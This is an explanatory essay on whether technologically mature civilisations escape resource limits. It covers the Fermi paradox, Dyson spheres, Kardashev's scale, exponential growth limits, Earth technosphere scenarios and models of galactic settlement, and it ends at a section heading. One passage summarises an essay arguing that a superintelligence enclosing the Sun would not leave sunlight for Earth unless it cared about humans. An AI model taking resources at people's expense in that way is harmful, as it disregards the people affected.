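# Technological singularity, civilisational maturity and resource limits: what they imply about contact with advanced civilisations

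## The claim and the terms it uses

Earth is the only known planet with technology, so any description of an older civilisation has to extrapolate from a single case. A popular extrapolation relies on the *technological singularity*, a period in which machines improve machines so fast that people can no longer predict progress. According to this reasoning, a civilisation that has passed through the singularity has matured and no longer runs short of energy or materials, so it has no reason to spread from star to star, take what others have or fight them for it.

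People often offer this reasoning as an answer to the *Fermi paradox*, a question named after the physicist Enrico Fermi. In *We're Not Insignificant After All*, Tegmark (2007) notes that many solar systems are billions of years older than ours. If advanced civilisations arose in many of them, some have a vast head start, so he asks where they are. Corbet (2025), in *A Less Terrifying Universe?*, adds that by some estimates a civilisation could spread across the Galaxy in a time that is short by astronomical standards, yet nobody has found a definite signal or artefact. The word "paradox" may be too strong, since Corbet also mentions researchers who think that searches have covered only a small part of what could be searched.

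Those searches look for *technosignatures*, signs of technology that can be detected from a distance. The examples in NASA's *Searching for Signs of Intelligent Life* include radio and laser pulses, industrial gases in a planet's atmosphere and city lights on its night side. Another is the infrared glow of a Dyson sphere or *Dyson swarm*, many collectors that surround a star and capture much of its light.

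Written out, the reasoning has four steps:

1. A technological singularity brings a civilisation to maturity.
2. A mature civilisation no longer runs short of resources.
3. A civilisation that runs short of nothing has no need to expand, take or compete.
4. We should therefore expect civilisations that are quiet or benevolent, or none that we can see.

*An optimistic solution to the Fermi paradox*, an essay on the online forum LessWrong, contains nearly the whole chain of reasoning. It describes hypothetical civilisations that go from their first strong radio broadcasts to a singularity in a century or two. Their members may then live as software, with no physical needs or desires and little interest in exploring space, so we hear nothing from them. The essay presents this as a playful exercise, but the steps also appear separately in more serious writing. Any of the four steps can fail even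 if the other three hold.

### Speed and level

*Technological maturity* is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for having productivity and control over nature close to the feasible maximum (Bostrom 2013, *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*). It refers to the level of technology a civilisation has reached, whereas a singularity refers to the speed of its progress, and rapid progress can stop before maturity. Corbet suspects that a singularity, if one happens at all, will change the virtual world far more than the physical one, and he expects technology to level off well short of the power to enclose a star. After such a singularity, a civilisation might have software beyond our understanding but power stations we would recognise, so it would not be mature.

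Slow progress can also lead to maturity. Bostrom (2009), in *The Future of Humanity*, conjectures that if research never effectively ceases, a civilisation will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could give it. The conjecture sets no time limit, so it would still hold if this took ten thousand years.

Both words also have other uses that can mislead. In ordinary speech a mature person is a wise one, and the rocket pioneer Konstantin Tsiolkovsky meant something similar in 1932 when, as Universe Today recounts, he credited the inhabitants of older planets with a maturity we have yet to reach. Bostrom does not use the term as praise. He avoids even the word "progress" for growing capability, because more capability need not make anything better, and he adds that a civilisation may obtain a capability and never use it. Wong and Bartlett, whose work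 Universe Today covers in *Maybe We Don't Hear From Aliens Because They Choose To Go Silent*, use "singularity" to mean a crisis in which population and energy demand head towards infinity within a finite time and outrun supply, so under their definition the chain would begin with a shortage.

### What it means not to run short

A civilisation is *resource-constrained* if limits on energy, matter, space, time or room for waste heat keep it from doing all that it wants. Its opposite sounds like one condition, but people use "post-scarcity" and similar phrases for at least three:

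- **Basic needs.** The civilisation gives everyone enough to live on in health and safety.
- **Every want.** It can supply whatever its members in fact want.
- **No binding limit.** No physical limit would stop it, however much it came to want.

A civilisation could have ended hunger long ago and still lack the energy for everything its members would like to compute, build or preserve. Whether it can satisfy every want depends on the wants as much as on the supply. A society with modest tastes might satisfy all its wants with the resources of one planet, but no longer be able to a generation later because tastes had changed. Being free of every binding limit is much harder, because the supply would have to be enough for any wants its members could have.

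Published definitions do not always fit neatly under one of these headings. *Projections of Earth's technosphere* (Haqq-Misra, Profitiliotis and Kopparapu, 2024) presents ten scenarios for Earth a thousand years from now, built partly by choosing between a scarcity economy, in which most resources are limited, and a non-scarcity economy, in which most are unlimited. The non-scarcity definition covers much more than basic needs, but "most" allows something to stay scarce, and one scarce thing that everyone wants is enough to compete over.

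Bostrom writes that mature technology would use matter, energy, space, time and negentropy (roughly, the order that any working system uses up as it runs) far more efficiently than ours does, and would let a civilisation harvest far more of them by settling space. These resources would still be limited, and his account of maturity does not promise otherwise. Tegmark made a similar point about superintelligence in a remark to the Guardian, reproduced by MIT News, that we would be held back by the laws of physics rather than by our own stupidity.

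Much of the chain's appeal comes from a shift between these meanings. A mature civilisation could plausibly feed and house everybody, but the next step assumes that it has no further use for resources. That would require it to have everything it wants and to go on having it.

### Stocks, flows and growth

Matter is a *stock*, a finite amount that remains available until someone uses it. Starlight is a *flow*, which arrives at a certain rate and is lost if nobody captures it. The Sun gives off about 1.2 × 10³⁴ joules a year, some twenty trillion times what humanity uses. The figure for human use, about 6 × 10²⁰ joules a year, comes from *Projections of Earth's technosphere* (2024), a study of starlight and stellar mass as limits to growth that shares its main title with the scenario paper.

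The study calls the most that a civilisation could draw from starlight within a given region its "luminosity limit", and it considers civilisations that might exceed this limit by drawing energy from the mass of stars. By Einstein's E = mc², the Sun's mass is equivalent to about 1.8 × 10⁴⁷ joules, which is as much energy as the Sun would give off in fifteen trillion years at its present rate, though nobody knows how to release more than a small part of it. *On Eating the Sun*, an essay from the same online community as LessWrong, treats the Sun mainly as a store of matter. The Sun holds almost all the mass within four light years, and the essay predicts that advanced AI will want that mass to make computers.

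Technology also determines how much of a stock counts as a resource. *Projections of Earth's Technosphere* (2026), a later paper in the same series on how civilisations collapse and recover, gives asteroid mining and nuclear fusion as developments that would increase the accessible supply without changing the total.

How long a large supply lasts depends on how demand grows. *Exponential growth* is growth by a fixed percentage of the current amount each year, so the yearly increase keeps getting bigger. An amount that grows at a yearly rate *r* is (1 + *r*)ᵗ times its starting size after *t* years. It doubles every ln 2 / ln(1 + *r*) years, which is roughly 70 divided by the percentage growth rate. The last column of the table shows how long a civilisation would take to go from using one per cent of its star's light to all of it.

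| Growth per year | Doubling time | Size after 100 years | From 1% of a star's light to all of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 70 years | 2.7 times | 463 years |
| 2% | 35 years | 7.2 times | 233 years |
| 7% | 10 years | 868 times | 68 years |

The 2024 study of starlight and stellar mass traces the 1% growth rate to Nikolai Kardashev, who ranked civilisations by the energy they use, and the 7% rate to Sebastian von Hoerner, who took it from the data of his day. More recent analyses put growth in energy use at around 2%. At any of these rates, growth soon reaches its limit. A civilisation that uses half its star's light can double its use only once before it uses all of it, and a second star of the same kind allows only one more doubling.

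Even an unlimited energy source does not remove every limit, because all energy use ends in *waste heat*, low-grade heat that has to radiate away. In *Waste Heat and Habitability*, Balbi and Lingam (2024) calculate that growth in energy use of about 1% a year would make an Earth-like planet uninhabitable within roughly a thousand years, whether the energy came from the star or from the planet's own fuels. At that rate, humanity's present energy use would grow about 21,000-fold in a thousand years, to more than double the energy Earth receives from sunlight.

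Growth may stop. The 2024 study allows for growth that slows to zero, and for efficiency gains, perhaps from AI, that let a civilisation keep developing without using ever more energy. Corbet points out that energy use per person in the United States has fallen since 1979. If wants level off, a power supply as large as a star's output could satisfy them for billions of years. The claim that maturity ends shortage would then be true in the sense that "every want" is met, although physical limits would not have changed.

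### From having enough to holding back

In the comments on a LessWrong post that quoted Tegmark's essay, one reader doubted that a superior intelligence would be so petty as to roam the universe for resources. Another replied that nobody else is using those resources and starlight is going to waste. That reader added that a single star lasts only billions of years, while all the matter in a galaxy could support a larger civilisation for far longer.

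The answer to the doubt about what such a mind would want is that it would lose resources by waiting. This is true of starlight, which cannot be recovered if it is not collected. It is less obvious for matter, which can be used later, although a star left alone keeps burning its fuel. Neither point proves that anyone would care about the loss. A third participant observed that many people dislike the idea of rubbish on the Moon, though they have little practical reason to, and asked why aliens should not have scruples of their own about using up the resources in space. The reply was that a single civilisation without such scruples would soon spread. The first commenter later settled for the weaker claim that we know too little about alien motives to assume that consumption comes first.

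Civilisations can also have motives for expansion unrelated to scarcity. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) describes one, insurance. Once machines design, build, launch and repair probes by themselves, each extra probe or archive requires few resources, while the disaster it insures against, extinction or the permanent loss of knowledge, is as bad as ever. On this account, abundance makes expansion more likely. Rivalry is another motive. Tegmark argues that once one form of life starts expanding, the others cannot safely ignore it, and a civilisation might then claim stars it had no use for.

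A superintelligence could also take resources it does not need. *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* describes one that builds a shell around the Sun, and humans who ask it to leave a gap for Earth's sunlight. The gap would let through about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's output. The same share of a 170 billion dollar fortune is 77 dollars, and the essay argues that very rich people do not hand over 77 dollars merely because a stranger asks. Their wealth makes the gift easy but gives them no reason to make it. A superintelligence that cared even slightly about humans would have a reason to leave the gap, so its decision depends on its values and hardly at all on how much energy it has.

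### From holding back to silence

A mature civilisation that stays at home may still be easy to see. The astronomer Jason Wright told NASA that solar panels in space that blocked 1% of a star's light would produce a huge infrared signature. *An optimistic solution to the Fermi paradox* predicts that advanced civilisations will have cut their waste to almost nothing, but the second law of thermodynamics rules out perfect efficiency, so they would still give off some heat. They might give it off at a lower temperature, which would make it harder for present instruments to detect.

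A civilisation could spread through its solar system, and a distant astronomer might still think the system was uninhabited. In three of the ten scenarios that Haqq-Misra and colleagues built, human technology has spread widely but Earth's spectrum looks the same as it did before agriculture. In one scenario, "Golden Age", civilisation extends from Venus to Neptune but uses only about a third more energy than humanity does today.

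Benevolence is a separate matter. The science writers Gilster and Cooper have discussed the common assumption that any civilisation old enough to meet us must be peaceful. Cooper objects that a xenophobic civilisation could be at peace with its own kind but malevolent towards life on other planets, or could owe its internal peace to a dictatorship.

Several explanations fit the silence. Scientific American's *Social Distancing on a Cosmic Scale* describes a version of the chain's ending, in which prosperous civilisations withdraw into sealed technological cocoons and stop emitting detectable signals. *Blink and you'll miss it* (2025) argues that the faster a civilisation's technology advances, the sooner it stops producing the kinds of signal our instruments can detect, though its demand for resources may be as great as ever. Corbet suggests that the Galaxy holds a modest number of civilisations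 whose technology levelled off not far above ours, and that none of them has either the means or the wish to build anything we could see.

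## 1960 to 1964: civilisations ranked by the energy they use

Two papers from the early 1960s still guide much of the search for advanced civilisations. The physicist Freeman Dyson wrote the first and the Soviet radio astronomer Nikolai Kardashev the second. Both men expected an older civilisation to use far more energy than ours, and therefore to be easier to find.

### Dyson's argument

When Dyson wrote, Giuseppe Cocconi and Philip Morrison had recently proposed listening for radio signals from nearby stars, which works only if someone is transmitting. According to *The Dyson Sphere Search* (2022), a post on the interstellar flight blog Centauri Dreams, Dyson wondered how astronomers could find a civilisation that had no interest in communicating. He proposed looking for its waste heat.

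In *Search for Artificial Stellar Sources of Infrared Radiation* (1960), Dyson argued that any civilisation we observe has very probably existed for millions of years, because industry develops over thousands of years and stars over billions. He assumed that by then it would have expanded to the limits of its resources, as the economist Thomas Malthus had said populations do. For a technically advanced species, those limits are the supplies of matter and energy.

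Dyson then asked what our solar system could supply. The Sun gives off about 4 × 10²⁶ watts, and Jupiter contains about 2 × 10²⁷ kilograms of material. At 1% a year, population and industry could grow a trillion-fold in roughly 3,000 years, enough to need supplies on this scale. Taking Jupiter apart and rearranging it would require about 10³⁷ joules, which is what the Sun radiates in 800 years. Spread over a sphere around the Sun at twice Earth's distance, Jupiter's mass would form a layer two to three metres thick, with about two tonnes per square metre. Dyson thought this was enough for a comfortable habitat and the machinery to use the sunlight falling on it.

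A structure like this has to give off as much energy as it takes in, or it would keep getting hotter. The sphere's area would be about 1.1 × 10²⁴ square metres, so each square metre would have to emit about 340 watts. An ideal radiator does that at 278 kelvin, or 5 °C, which is within Dyson's range of 200 to 300 kelvin. An object at that temperature radiates in the infrared, at wavelengths around 10 micrometres, about twenty times those of visible light. From far away, the star would not be visible, and a dark object as large as a planet's orbit would give off the star's power as heat.

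Earth's atmosphere lets through infrared light between 8 and 12 micrometres, so telescopes on the ground could look for this glow. Dyson doubted that the instruments of his day could scan the whole sky, so he suggested starting with visible stars that were unusually bright at 10 micrometres. Some starlight might still be visible if a civilisation lacked the material to enclose its star completely, or enclosed only one star of a pair.

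Waste heat is worth searching for because a civilisation gives it off however it uses its energy and whether or not it wants contact. An infrared glow is not proof of technology, however, because young stars that are still contracting and stars surrounded by dust can glow at similar temperatures. Infrared surveys have so far confirmed no Dyson sphere.

The weakest part of the argument is its assumption about growth. Dyson wrote that he was describing only what may have happened in other systems, but he then said he expected any intelligent species to surround its star within a few thousand years of industrialising. His figures show that a civilisation could build such a sphere, but not why it would. A civilisation whose population and industry levelled off early would never need one. The design also needed changing. Nachtrieb and Smith (2026), in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*,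 describe a rigid shell as unstable and mechanically impossible, and prefer a swarm of separate collectors. Dyson himself called the sphere "a little joke" in a 2008 interview quoted by Centauri Dreams.

### Kardashev's three types

Kardashev was interested in deliberate signals. As Centauri Dreams' *What Kardashev Really Said* (2014) explains, he asked how powerful a transmission from space would have to be for ordinary radio telescopes to detect it. A signal sent in all directions weakens with the square of the distance, so reaching ten times farther takes a hundred times the power. The answers were large, and he divided civilisations into three types according to the power they had available:

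- **Type I** used about 4 × 10¹² watts, roughly what humanity used in 1964.
- **Type II** could use all the energy its star radiates, about 4 × 10²⁶ watts. Kardashev gave the completion of a Dyson sphere as an example.
- **Type III** had energy on the scale of its galaxy, about 4 × 10³⁷ watts.

Later writers redefined Type I as the power available to a planet. Some set it at 10¹⁶ watts and others at all the sunlight that reaches Earth, about 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts. Humanity now uses about 2 × 10¹³ watts, which is five times Kardashev's original Type I but at most a five-hundredth of the modern one. A common formula turns the types into a continuous scale:

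*K* = (log₁₀ *P* − 6) / 10

Here *P* is power in watts, and humanity's present *K* is 0.73. *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026), a review of possible signs of technology, projects that humanity will reach Type I around 2500 if energy use keeps growing as it has since 1975.

### How long it would take to need a whole star

Kardashev admitted that the figures he got from growth of 1% a year seemed inordinately high, but saw no reason why growth should slow much. The time needed to go from one level of power to another is

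*t* = ln(*P*₁ / *P*₀) / ln(1 + *r*)

where *P*₀ is the starting power, *P*₁ the final power and *r* the yearly growth rate. To get from today's 2 × 10¹³ watts to the Sun's 4 × 10²⁶ watts, energy use has to grow by a factor of 2 × 10¹³. The natural logarithm of that factor is 30.6, and ln(1.01) is 0.00995, so the answer is about 3,100 years. Kardashev started from the lower energy use of 1964 and got 3,200 years, with 5,800 years to match a hundred billion stars like the Sun.

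These dates depend little on how bright the star is. At 1% growth a year, a civilisation would take only 231 years longer to need the whole output of a star ten times as bright. The growth rate matters much more, since at 2% a year the time to Type II falls to about 1,550 years. Nachtrieb and Smith, one of whom works for the space company Blue Origin, point out that AI's electricity use has recently grown by about 15% a year. If all energy use grew that fast, humanity would need the Sun's whole output in little more than two centuries. But AI accounted for only 1.5% of the world's electricity use in 2024, and a small industry can grow faster than the whole economy can.

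Gurovich (2026), in *Kardashev's Conundrum*, tested the 1% assumption against world energy figures from 1965 to 2024, when use rose from about 5 to 20 trillion watts. The best exponential fit grows by 2.01% a year, but linear growth of 244 billion watts a year fits equally well. At that linear rate, humanity's energy use would match the Sun's output after about 1.6 × 10¹⁵ years, more than 100,000 times the age of the universe. Gurovich also argues that waste heat and other limits rule out continued exponential growth, and concludes that Type II civilisations are unlikely.

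The energy record is too short to support much of that conclusion. It covers two doublings of energy use, and humanity would need another 44 to match the Sun's output. Two curves that look the same over sixty years can give dates that differ by a factor of a trillion. The case against Type II therefore depends on the physical limits, and the record mainly shows how much Kardashev's dates depend on the curve he chose.

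### More advanced, hungrier and easier to see

Dyson and Kardashev both assumed that a more advanced civilisation needs more resources, which is why they thought we could see one. Dyson's civilisation has grown until it uses everything its star provides and has only just enough. Both men would have rejected the second step in the chain of reasoning about maturity, that a mature civilisation no longer runs short. If they were wrong, a civilisation could be far ahead of us and still use too little energy for their methods to find it.

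Power is also a crude measure of how advanced a civilisation is. As Gurovich notes, a civilisation that wastes its energy gets the same rank as one that uses the same amount for sophisticated computing. In 1998 the cosmologist John Barrow proposed ranking civilisations instead by the smallest things they can manipulate. On this scale, a civilisation could keep advancing without needing a second planet.

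Others think that a civilisation's energy use grows largely regardless of its choices. *Competition for Survival and the Law of Maximum Entropy Production* (2026) defends a proposed law of nature under which systems tend to follow whatever path uses up the available energy fastest. Entropy measures, roughly, how far energy has spread out and become useless for doing work. Energy radiated by a Dyson swarm at 278 kelvin carries about twenty times as much entropy as it did when it left the Sun's surface at about 5,800 kelvin. Enclosing a star therefore fits the proposed law, and the paper concludes that the climb up Kardashev's scale is "not optional or cultural" for any long-lived technological biosphere.

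The second law of thermodynamics, which physicists do accept, is much weaker because it does not determine how much energy anyone must use. A single civilisation that used energy at a steady rate for a million years would refute the stronger law. We know of no civilisation that old, so the question remains open.

### The scale as an upper limit

Kardashev's types look like stages that a civilisation passes through. Haqq-Misra, Vidal and Profitiliotis, in the *Projections of Earth's Technosphere* study of starlight and stellar mass, instead treat them as points on the luminosity limit, their ceiling on the energy that a region's starlight can supply, and fit a line to it:

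*E* ≈ 10¹³·⁴ × *R*¹·⁵

*E* is energy in joules per year and *R* is the radius of the region in metres. Increasing the radius tenfold raises the limit by a factor of about 32. The formula is a rough fit for regions ranging in size from a planet to the observable universe.

No civilisation that lives on starlight can quite reach the limit, because some useful energy is lost whenever energy changes form. The useful energy it gets, *X*, must therefore be less than the starlight available, *S*. This would not make the civilisation much harder to see, since the lost energy also becomes waste heat. A swarm that caught 90% of its star's light would give off all of that 90% as heat, regardless of how much work the civilisation got from it.

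The study's more important point is that a civilisation's territory and energy use can grow separately. A civilisation that settled distant moons but used a tiny fraction of the energy in its region would fall far below the limit, and searches for Type II civilisations would miss it.

A civilisation could also exceed the limit by drawing energy from a star's mass. One proposal, star-lifting, is to remove material from the star, which can also prolong its life. Vidal's more speculative idea is the "stellivore", a living or technological system that feeds on a star. He suggests that some known pairs of stars, in which a dense object pulls gas from its companion, might be stellivores. Astronomers already explain such pairs by ordinary physics, so supporting his idea would require finding behaviour that ordinary physics would not produce, such as a controlled flow of gas or steered motion towards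 another star.

Access to the mass of a star would allow a civilisation to use far more energy, but even a stellivore, a civilisation that consumes its star, would eventually need new supplies. In one scenario, a civilisation's demand for computing heats up its planet, which it turns into fuel for fusion reactors. When that fuel runs low, the civilisation starts consuming its star, and later it has to travel to another one.

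### Ten projections of Earth's next thousand years

Dyson and Kardashev extended one trend into the future. Haqq-Misra, Profitiliotis and Kopparapu tried to avoid this in their *Projections of Earth's Technosphere* scenarios. They combined two kinds of economy, four kinds of political rule and two kinds of social structure with 360 combinations of technological features, which gave 5,760 possible futures. They discarded combinations that seemed inconsistent, such as rule by one person in an egalitarian society, and merged similar ones until ten were left. They used Anthropic's language model Claude to draft descriptions and arguments about consistency, but corrected its mistakes and made the decisions themselves. For each of the ten futures, they then worked out how people would meet their needs and what technology an astronomer might detect.

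The table lists the ten scenarios in order of energy use. For comparison, humanity now uses 6 × 10²⁰ joules a year. The growth rates are those at the end of the thousand years.

| Scenario | Economy | Joules per year | Growth per year | Extent of technology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Living with the Land | Scarcity | 3 × 10¹⁹ | None | Earth |
| Restoration | Non-scarcity | 3 × 10²⁰ | None | Earth |
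| Golden Age | Non-scarcity | 8 × 10²⁰ | None | Venus to Neptune |
| Ouroboros | Scarcity | 2 × 10²¹ | Repeated growth and collapse | Earth and Moon |
| Big Brother is Watching | Scarcity | 2 × 10²¹ | 0.12% | Venus to Neptune |
| Out of Eden | Non-scarcity | 2 × 10²¹ | None | Mercury to the edge of the solar wind |
| Transhumanism | Non-scarcity | 3 × 10²¹ | None | Venus to the Kuiper Belt |
| Wild West | Scarcity | 8 × 10²¹ | 0.26% | Earth to the asteroid belt |
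| Sword of Damocles | Scarcity | 2 × 10²² | 0.35% | Venus to the Kuiper Belt |
| Deus Ex Machina | Non-scarcity | 10²⁵ | 0.98% | Mercury to the edge of the solar wind |

Deus Ex Machina is the only scenario that passes Type I, and the only one whose growth comes close to Kardashev's 1%. A civilisation of sentient AIs leaves Earth, builds megastructures across the solar system and begins to explore beyond it. The humans who stay behind live in a post-scarcity economy with technology the AIs left them. The AIs also have faster-than-light travel, which known physics provides no way to achieve, so the scenario is "plausible" only in a loose sense.

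In four of the five non-scarcity scenarios, the civilisation has stopped growing, while in the fifth it uses 500 times as much energy as in any other scenario in the table. Abundance in these scenarios is therefore compatible with both a steady civilisation and a rapidly growing one. This counts against any simple rule that plenty ends expansion, although it rests on a judgement about which futures are coherent, not on observation of any civilisation.

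The numbers also depend on the strong assumption that new demands for energy and better efficiency will cancel out. Energy use in the scenarios is therefore population multiplied by a fixed 75 billion joules per person per year, close to today's world average. It grows only when population does, so the scenarios cannot show whether people with more advanced technology would each want more energy.

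Thousand-year scenarios also cannot test whether civilisations eventually enclose their stars. If energy use grows by a steady 1% a year, a civilisation passes Type I within a thousand years but needs another two thousand to reach Type II. Kardashev would therefore also have expected no Type II civilisation in these scenarios.

*Projections of Earth's Technosphere* calls its ten scenarios plausible and assigns them no probabilities. Radio signals leak into space in nine of them, but it warns against concluding that 90% of civilisations would leak them. Other researchers using the same method might write different futures. Its study of stellar mass also raises the possibility of bias, because all ten scenarios keep both humans and Earth's biosphere. A civilisation that wants to protect its home planet has reason to spread out before it greatly increases its energy use. The scenarios can show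 that rapid growth is one assumption among several, and can give astronomers a wider range of targets.

A 2025 follow-up to *Projections of Earth's Technosphere*, by the same three researchers, used the scenarios to plan observations. NASA's planned Habitable Worlds Observatory, which may launch in the 2040s, could detect raised levels of carbon dioxide and nitrogen dioxide in up to eight of them. The other two, Out of Eden and Deus Ex Machina, are among those in which Earth's atmosphere looks as it did before agriculture. A telescope that studied only the most Earth-like planet in the system would therefore find no sign of technology in the scenario that uses the most energy, though that scenario's megastructures might still be detectable in the infrared.

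## 1975 to 2002: whether settling other stars could keep up with growth

A civilisation that already uses all the light of its own star must go to other stars for more energy. Kardashev's growth rate of 1% a year would require a hundred billion stars within 5,800 years. Light takes about 100,000 years to cross the Galaxy, so no civilisation could reach that many stars in time.

From 1975 onwards, researchers worked out how fast a civilisation could spread from star to star, and how much growth the new stars could support. A civilisation could probably settle the whole Galaxy in a small fraction of the Galaxy's age. But if its energy use grew by 1% a year, it would need more energy than new stars could supply within about 1,300 years of using all the light from its first star.

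### Hart's argument

The astrophysicist Michael Hart (1975), in *An Explanation for the Absence of Extraterrestrials on Earth*, began with the observation, which he called Fact A, that no intelligent beings from outer space are on Earth now. He considered four kinds of explanation. Travel between stars might be too difficult, other civilisations might not want to come, they might not have had time, or they might have come but not stayed. He found all four inadequate and concluded that we are probably the first civilisation in the Galaxy.

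Hart imagined ships that travel at a tenth of the speed of light. A trip to Sirius, one of the nearest stars, would take 88 years, so the travellers would need very long lives or suspended animation, or their descendants would have to finish the journey. He estimated that a ship powered by nuclear fusion would need about nine times its own weight in fuel to reach full speed and slow down on arrival.

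Hart then supposed that humanity sends expeditions to the hundred nearest stars, all within 20 light years, and that the colonies send out expeditions of their own. If nobody paused between voyages, the border of the settled region would advance at the speed of the ships and cross most of the Galaxy in 650,000 years. If each pause lasted about as long as a voyage, the time would roughly double. Hart therefore reasoned that any civilisation that hasn't had time to reach us must have started less than two million years ago. That civilisation and ours would then have appeared within one five-thousandth of the Galaxy's age, which is about ten billion years.

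Later work on the ages of planets makes such a coincidence look even less likely. *Fermi's Paradox* (Ćirković 2009) cites calculations by Charles Lineweaver and colleagues in which the median Earth-like planet in the Galaxy is about 1.9 billion years older than Earth. Most civilisations would then have had a head start far longer than the time Hart allowed for crossing the Galaxy.

### The monocultural fallacy

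Hart's reply to explanations based on motive has held up better than his choice of ships. He argued that a motive can account for Fact A only if it holds for every species, at every time since that species became able to travel between stars. If the inhabitants of a planet circling Vega preferred contemplation to travel, that could explain why they stayed at home in 600,000 BC, but cultures change, and a thousand years later their descendants might have wanted to explore. Even if they never did, their tastes would not explain why nobody came from Procyon, Sirius or Altair.

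Wright, Mullan and colleagues (2014), in *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies*, gave the name *monocultural fallacy* to the error of taking a motive that could plausibly hold for one culture and applying it to all cultures of all species throughout the Galaxy's history. The idea that mature civilisations stay at home because they have everything they need is open to this objection. Even if it is true of nearly all of them, the few exceptions could still settle the Galaxy.

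The strength of the objection depends on how many civilisations there have been. If each one independently has a 90% chance of never expanding, the chance that all *n* stay at home is 0.9ⁿ, which is 73% for three civilisations, 35% for ten and about 1 in 38,000 for a hundred. A widespread preference for staying at home could therefore explain the silence of three civilisations quite well. Wright and colleagues answer that anyone who assumes so few civilisations has already accepted that intelligent life is rare, as Hart believed. This is a good answer to people who expect thousands of civilisations, but having three quiet civilisations in the galaxy is still different from having none, particularly for anyone hoping to make contact.

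The calculation also assumes that civilisations choose independently, which they would not do if something affected them all. Ćirković prefers explanations that need few separate causes. One of his examples is a gamma-ray burst, an explosion in space that could cause mass extinctions across much of the Galaxy at once. The laws of physics could also affect all civilisations in a common way, since every civilisation has to obey them.

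Thomas Hair has suggested a social cause. In his simulations, the first civilisation in the Galaxy could appear tens or hundreds of millions of years before the next, which might give it time to establish a lasting rule against interfering with other species. A reader of Centauri Dreams doubted that any rule could last that long, because if twenty settled stars near the Sun each had a new culture every century, twenty million cultures would have to keep the rule over a hundred million years. The rule would also have to protect planets where intelligence had not yet evolved.

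Hart's reply can also work with a single species, provided that its colonies are free to differ. Wright and colleagues think distance makes such differences unavoidable, because colonies that wait decades for an answer to a message cannot act together, so a species spread over many stars becomes a collection of separate cultures. But a species that has never left home could keep in touch easily and might remain under one government, so distance gives no reason to think that some of its members would eventually leave.

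Machines could also be better than people at passing on a purpose unchanged. Wiley (2011), in *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth*, argues that self-replicating probes need not run out of control, because they could copy themselves throughout the Galaxy with very few dangerous errors. Sending one probe to each star would take roughly a hundred billion copies, whereas a human body goes through about ten thousand trillion cell divisions in a lifetime, and many people never get cancer. If he is right about the accuracy of copying, a civilisation could also build machines that kept a rule against settling certain places for millions of years. Hart's appeal to changing cultures would have much less force against such machines.

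### Newman and Sagan's slow border

William Newman and Carl Sagan thought that Hart had confused the speed of a ship with the speed of settlement. Their *Galactic Civilizations* (1978 preprint, published in 1981) compared settlement with the history of exploration on Earth. The Phoenicians founded Carthage, the Carthaginians founded ports in Spain, and Spain later sent ships to America, where the United States eventually began to explore the solar system. Centuries or millennia passed before each colony could start exploring for itself. A new colony on another planet might need even longer, so faster ships would make little difference.

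Newman and Sagan treated settlers like animals spreading into new country. In one dimension, one of their equations is

∂ρ/∂*t* = *γρ*(1 − *ρ*/*ρ*ₛ) + ∂/∂*x* [*D*(*ρ*/*ρ*ₛ) ∂ρ/∂*x*]

Here *ρ* is the population density, *ρ*ₛ is the highest density that the planets can support, *γ* is the yearly growth rate and *D* measures how readily people emigrate. The first term on the right makes the population of each planet grow and then level off. The second moves people from crowded places to emptier ones, and does so faster where crowding is worse. The solution settles into a border that advances at a constant speed:

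*v* = √(*Dγ* / 2)

For their standard case, Newman and Sagan assumed population growth of 0.01% a year and about ten light years between habitable planets. They set emigration at a rate equivalent to Earth's population sending out one ship of a few thousand people every century. With these values, the border of the settled region would advance at about one kilometre a second, more slowly than the Voyager probes travel. It would take tens of billions of years to cross the Galaxy, longer than the universe has existed.

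The paper's main result concerns a much shorter journey, from the nearest independent civilisation to Earth. That civilisation's border would take about 30 million years to reach us if its population grew, and about 13 billion years if it did not. In the first case, it would settle more than 200,000 planetary systems on the way. Newman and Sagan concluded that nobody has settled Earth because there are "too many worlds to be conquered" in the time that civilisations spend expanding.

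They expected slow growth everywhere because even expansion at the speed of light cannot support rapid population growth for long, so every lasting civilisation has to control its numbers. This limit is physical and applies to all species, so the argument avoids Hart's objection.

The conclusion that settlement must be slow depends on assuming that crowding is the reason for sending ships and that nearly all the ships leave from planets near the border. In an earlier simulation by Eric Jones, every full planet sends out colonists, and with ships travelling at a tenth of light speed they fill the Galaxy in about ten million years. Newman and Sagan replied that planets in the interior would need nearly all their resources to maintain themselves, leaving too little for starships. That may be true of planets with no surplus, but it is less convincing for a civilisation that has stopped growing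 while it still has energy to spare.

A civilisation also need not wait until it is crowded to explore. Wiley points out that it could send self-replicating probes ahead of any settlers, and cites estimates of 4 million to 300 million years for them to reach the whole Galaxy. Probes and settlers could travel in the same ships if the civilisation itself consisted of computers. Newman and Sagan also suggested that very old civilisations would have changed so much that they no longer wanted colonies. This explanation again depends on a motive, so Hart's objection applies.

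### Landis's gaps

The physicist Geoffrey Landis (1998), in *The Fermi Paradox*, used the differences between colonies that Hart had emphasised. The paper, which he first presented at a NASA symposium in 1993, applied percolation theory, the mathematics of how a liquid spreads through a porous material. The website Mind Matters (2021) quotes some of his assumptions, including that a civilisation can found colonies only within a maximum distance and that colonies soon become culturally independent.

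Suppose each new colony has some chance of becoming a civilisation that sends out its own ships, and otherwise never sends any. If the chance is too low, colonies that don't send ships eventually surround those that do, and the expansion ends. Above a threshold, which is about 31% for stars in a cubic grid where each has six neighbours in range, the expansion can continue indefinitely but leaves gaps behind colonies that refuse to expand. These gaps can be very large when the chance is just above the threshold. According to Wright and colleagues, models like this can produce empty regions thousands of light years across, and Earth could be in one of them.

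The model allows cultures to differ, but it requires colonies that choose to stay at home to keep doing so, so Hart's point that a society can change its mind still counts against it. After a million years, a colony that once had no interest in travel might have a completely different society, and a single expedition from it could begin to settle the empty region beyond.

Thomas Hair and Andrew Hedman tested the idea with a three-dimensional percolation model, which Centauri Dreams described in 2012. With ships travelling at no more than 1% of light speed, the settled region grew by about 500 light years in 250,000 years, fast enough to fill the Galaxy in less than 50 million years. Large gaps appeared early on, but colonies later filled most of them, and the largest left was about 30 light years wide. Hair and Hedman thought that colonies around such a small gap would almost certainly have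 noticed Earth after a century of radio broadcasts. Landis's gaps may therefore be temporary, although how long they last depends on how often colonies try again to settle them.

### Stars that move

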